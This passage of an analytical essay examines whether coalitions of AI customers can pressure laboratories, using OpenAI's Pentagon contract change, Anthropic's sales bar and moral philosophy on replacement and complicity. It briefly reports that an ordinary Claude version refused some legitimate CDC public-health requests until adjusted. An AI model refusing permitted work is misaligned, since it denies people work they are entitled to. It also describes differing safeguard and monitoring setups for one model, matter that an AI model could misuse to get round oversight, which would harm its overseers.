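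No public figure shows how many paying subscribers left. Even if all 1.5 million had been $20-a-month subscribers and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $360 million, less than 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Many people who removed the app had probably never paid, and some may have returned. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February and more than a billion by August, so new users outnumbered any who left for good.

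OpenAI did change one term of its Pentagon contract. On 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would amend the contract to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and admitted that the original deal had looked opportunistic. The timing suggests that public reaction mattered, but OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and its own staff, some of whom later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. There is no sign that the campaign changed how OpenAI trains, tests or releases its models. In May OpenAI and other companies agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

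This is roughly what the threshold model predicts. Adding a sentence to one customer's contract costs very little, so a threat to a small share of revenue can be enough to obtain it. The campaign is much weaker evidence that customers could win an expensive change, such as a delayed release.

Anthropic was short of computing power, so some of the users who switched to Claude probably displaced other customers, who may then have turned to OpenAI.

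### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned firms

Anthropic already refused to sell in China, and in September 2025 it chose to also bar any company, wherever it operated, that was more than half owned by firms based in countries where Claude was unavailable. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and Amodei later spoke of several hundred million. Anthropic's annualised revenue was a little over $5 billion at the time of the change, so losing $300 million a year would have meant losing about 6 per cent of it.

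Both figures come from Anthropic, which benefits from appearing willing to make sacrifices. It said that Chinese law could force such firms to share data with intelligence services, and that the firms could use Claude to help build competing models. The second reason is partly commercial. Still, Anthropic gave up paying customers, and the Chinese laboratory Zhipu promptly offered free use of its models to those who moved from Claude.

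Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the following year. Most of that growth came from rising demand for AI, particularly for writing software, and would probably have happened without the bar, so the bar may still have cost Anthropic revenue.

The bar slightly reduces the revenue leakage that a coalition would face at Anthropic, because it removes one group of possible replacement customers. But a laboratory that had just lost a fifth of its sales might relax a rule it adopted while growing fast. Anthropic accepted a loss of perhaps 6 per cent of its revenue although no buyer had demanded the bar, and that loss is close to the 5 per cent used for compliance costs in the threshold model. The threshold may therefore be zero for conditions that Anthropic's managers already favour.

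### One model sold under different safeguards

Laboratories already sell the same underlying model to different customers with different safeguards. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said that they are one model. Fable, which anyone can buy, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

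The ordinary version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The government's version, Claude Gov, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and its monitoring cannot affect the model's behaviour. In 2025, the ordinary version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for public health work.

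These examples are good evidence that a laboratory can meet product-level conditions by splitting its product, and they allow a rough estimate of what a split costs. Anthropic maintains dedicated models for government customers even though agencies supply less than 1 per cent of its revenue. If those sales alone justify the expense, a second version costs less than about 1 per cent of the company's margin, half the lower figure used earlier. If selling the compliant version to outside buyers would cost 10 per cent of the margin on those sales, a coalition would need more than 90 per cent of all sales before Anthropic preferred a single version for everyone. The true cost of a second version may be higher, because Anthropic may also value the defence contractors who use Claude and the prospect of larger government contracts.

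A hospital worried about harmful advice to its patients would benefit from a version with stricter filters. But Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so someone who stole them would have the same model whichever version the hospital had bought.

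## Moral argument: whether leakage removes the reason to join

A hospital that stops buying from a laboratory may simply make room for another customer. Its managers could then argue as follows:

1. If the hospital declines to buy, another customer will buy the same amount.
2. The laboratory's revenue, its conduct and the risk to everyone else will then be the same as if the hospital had bought.
3. A buyer has a duty to refuse only if refusing makes the outcome better.
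4. So the hospital has no duty to refuse.

This replacement argument depends on the prediction that leakage will be complete, in both quantity and revenue, and on the moral claim that only outcomes can create a duty to refuse.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover analysed the argument in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. In one example, a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons agrees that the research should not happen but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise do it. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way, and Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, reports that politicians commonly use the argument to defend sales to oppressive regimes.

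Glover points out that the argument would justify almost anything, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. But it is hard to refute for anyone who, like Glover, judges acts by their consequences. Glover mainly answers it by looking at side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do more useful research, may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects build on themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. For example, a small party that gains votes looks more electable and so gains more votes. A coalition that gains members may attract more in the same way. Glover accepts, though, that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other job prospects might be right to take the job.

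Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, badly needs work. An older colleague offers him a post in a weapons laboratory and says that if he declines, it will go to a chemist who would pursue the research more eagerly. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer, because such reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as just one more factor to weigh.

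### Partial, full and harmful replacement

When leakage is partial, the argument's prediction is false. If hospitals give up 100 units of AI use and other buyers take up 44, total use still falls by 56. In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) use an estimate for American poultry in which a million extra purchases lead farms to raise only about 760,000 more birds, because the higher price puts off some other shoppers. They argue that the case against buying would hold even if each purchase added only a quarter of a chicken, since they think a bird's suffering far outweighs the pleasure of eating it. Leakage of 44 per cent removes 44 per cent of the good that a refusal does. This defeats the reason to refuse only if the remaining good is worth less than what the buyer gives up by refusing.

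This argument works for harms that grow with use, but a laboratory either accepts outside testing or doesn't. Glover illustrates the first kind of case with a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl instead of stealing one villager's whole lunch. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the whole village goes hungry, so Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Glover does not apply this reasoning to elections, where a vote that leaves the winner unchanged has contributed nothing to the result. Similarly, a buyer who joins a coalition without changing the laboratory's decision has contributed nothing to that decision.

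The replacement argument is most persuasive when leakage is full and the new customer resembles the old one. Even then, a laboratory that can replace any one buyer may be unable to replace all of them. Suppose a coalition has 20 members who each account for 1 per cent of a laboratory's sales, and waiting customers would buy capacity equal to 12 per cent of its sales. The laboratory can fully replace any member that leaves alone, but if all 20 leave, it can replace only 12 and loses 8 per cent of its sales.

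The members therefore cannot use the argument as a group, though each can individually. Some philosophers conclude that the group has a duty of its own. Kagan (2011) replies in *Do I Make a Difference?* that it is unclear how the group's duty becomes a member's duty, especially if it conflicts with what that member ought to do as an individual.

If the replacement customer has worse uses for the model, refusal may do harm. This is George's situation, and harm-weighted leakage measures it. Someone who cares only about results should then keep buying, unless refusing has a good enough chance of changing the laboratory's conduct. Glover considers a scientist who takes the weapons job and works as slowly as possible without getting dismissed, but warns that a habit of deceit is hard to confine to one part of a person's life. A hospital can be more honest than this scientist by saying openly what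 it wants the laboratory to change while it keeps buying.

### The chance of being decisive

Kagan's own answer relies on probability. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases make no difference to the next order, but one in 25 triggers another crate. A shopper who cannot tell which purchase that will be has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 birds, which is one bird on average.

Kagan then corrects a detail by noting that a shopper's place in the line does not matter, because if the 25th customer had stayed at home, the next one would have triggered the order. If 67 people buy chickens that day, the butcher orders two crates and would have done so without any one of them. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, and the chance of that is again 1 in 25.

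The same reasoning can justify joining a coalition. Suppose that:

- Each member accounts for 0.1 per cent of a laboratory's sales.
- The laboratory will accept outside testing if at least 190 firms join, which makes the threshold share 19 per cent.
- A hospital values the testing at $100 million, counting the benefit to everyone.
- Membership costs the hospital $200,000.

The hospital changes the outcome only if exactly 189 others join. If it considers every number from 101 to 300 equally likely, its chance of being decisive is 1 in 200:

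expected benefit = $100 million ÷ 200 = $500,000

This is more than twice the cost, so the hospital should join, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

Budolfson (2018) objects in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know more than this. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if sales passed 18,000, but they never come close. A customer's chance of triggering the extra 5,000 is therefore far below 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is almost zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as wholesalers who sell surplus meat for dog food. A laboratory's queue of customers would be another such buffer.

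The hospital's figures show how much this can matter. In the last two rows below, the number of other members follows a bell curve and is within 20 of the expected number about two thirds of the time.

| Other members the hospital expects | Chance of being decisive | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 101 to 300 | 1 in 200 | $500,000 |
| About 180 | 1 in 55 | $1.8 million |
| About 120 | 1 in 19,000 | $5,000 |

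If exactly 190 firms joined and succeeded, the average benefit per member would be about $526,000. For a hospital that expects 120 others to join, the expected benefit is only 1 per cent of that, and membership would cost 40 times the expected benefit.

Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, so a purchase that crosses one has a larger effect. Buffers also matter less over time, because a rancher who absorbs a loss this year has less to invest next year. Above all, Hedden argues, ordinary shoppers do not know where the thresholds are, whereas the T-shirt example supplies that information.

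McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, similarly argue that a shopper can't tell from the unsold meat on the shelf how close the shop is to changing its order. They add that farming is so competitive that some producer is always on the verge of closing, and a small fall in price can put it out of business.

Isaacs and colleagues dispute the claim that the supply chain absorbs a single purchase before it can affect production. If each stage passed on only a tenth of the changes in orders, a million purchases would lose the same proportion of their effect as one. Since large changes in demand plainly affect production, small ones must have some effect on average. Assuming fairly modest uncertainty about how much chicken Americans will eat in a year, they estimate that buying one chicken adds at least 0.68 of a bird to production.

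These replies are convincing for chickens but weaker for AI. Thousands of farms raise poultry, many of them barely profitable, while only a few laboratories lead in AI, and at least one of them earns wide margins on serving customers. A coalition also knows how many members it has and roughly what they spend, and Hedden concedes that good evidence of being far from a threshold lowers the expected effect, just as polls showing that a race is not close lower the expected effect of a vote.

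Budolfson's objection therefore succeeds against a coalition like the hypothetical one of public agencies, which accounted for 1.3 per cent of Anthropic's sales. It is much less persuasive against the coalition of large companies, which accounted for 17 per cent. The estimated threshold for that coalition was 8 or 19 per cent, depending on the queue. Outsiders can only guess at the queue, so a company thinking of joining would have a real chance of being decisive.

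A firm may instead be confident that the coalition will succeed without it. Glover discusses the view that it is unfair to let others do the work, and an analogy with eight people who offer to push a car uphill when six would be enough. Glover replies that voting is different, because someone who stops pushing makes the others push harder, but someone who does not vote burdens nobody. If coalition members share the cost of lawyers and technical advisers, their situation is more like pushing the car, and a firm that stays out but still benefits from the tested model treats them unfairly.

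### Complicity and clean hands

Other philosophers deny that a duty to refuse depends on making a difference. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, even if it would have happened without them. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that almost no single crew affected the result.

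This fits a customer only loosely, since a hospital that buys transcription software does not intend to take part in releasing an untested model. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong is enough for complicity, even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. They treat complicity as a matter of degree and accept that good reasons can outweigh it.

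Budolfson thinks that replacement weakens this case too. If a purchase makes no difference to a company's revenue, it does not benefit the company, so it is hard to see how the buyer supports the wrong. The hospital is in this position when revenue leakage is 100 per cent. One reply is that the hospital's money did pay for the laboratory's chips, even though another customer's money would otherwise have done so. Most people reason this way about a hired killer, whom they blame even if the employer could have hired someone else. Martin, as summarised by McMullen and Halteman, proposes instead that consumers share responsibility by belonging to a group whose function is to signal demand.

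Complicity also requires that the laboratory is doing something wrong. This is fairly clear if the laboratory helps a government spy unlawfully on its citizens. It is more debatable if the laboratory tests its own models and does not let outsiders repeat the tests. The complicity argument is therefore weaker for a coalition that asks for outside testing than for one that opposes mass surveillance.

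A buyer may also just not want to fund a practice it condemns. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a brave person can refuse to take part in lies even if those lies go on to rule the world. The objection is that refusing protects the buyer's record and not the people at risk. Glover recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull a wicked woman out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave to a beggar. When other sinners cling to it, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and it breaks and she falls back into the lake.

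Williams answers the charge of self-indulgence by arguing that a person who cannot bring himself to act is not just avoiding an unpleasant feeling, because the feeling expresses a judgement that the act would be wrong. Glover replies that such feelings can outlive the beliefs behind them, as when an atheist feels guilty about missing church. He also warns against confusing people with their decisions, since one can admire someone's refusal to kill and still think the refusal was a mistake.

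The objection is strong when the buyer keeps its own record clean but leaves other people worse off, as in George's case or if a gang of fraudsters takes over the hospital's capacity. It has little force when the new customer is another hospital, because the refusal then leaves the people at risk no worse off. The burden falls on the hospital that refuses and on any patients who lose a useful tool.

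### A coalition below its threshold share

The replacement argument implies that a coalition far below its threshold and unlikely to grow should disband, because its members' sacrifice would change nothing. It also implies that members should quickly start buying again if riskier customers are taking their place.

The expected-effect view supports recruiting, particularly once the coalition nears the range where the threshold might lie. It also supports making membership cheap. Firms could sign a pledge that takes effect only when the signatories account for an agreed share of the laboratory's sales. Until then nobody leaves, so no capacity passes to worse users. If signing costs the hospital $3,000 of a lawyer's time instead of $200,000, even the $5,000 expected benefit in the table's last row is enough to justify it. It is difficult to choose a share high enough for the members' departure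 to have an effect but low enough for the coalition to reach.

On the complicity view, members should keep their conditions whatever the coalition's size, and a firm could do so alone. Lepora and Goodin's version allows an exception when leaving would do more harm than staying. In *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism*, Schwarz (2025) proposes the milder view that being vegan is morally good but not necessarily a duty. A small coalition could take the same view of its conditions without accusing other buyers of doing wrong.

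Members who refuse on principle are useful even to those who care only about results. They will leave whether or not they expect the laboratory to replace them, which gives the laboratory more reason to believe the coalition's threat and so lowers the threshold share.
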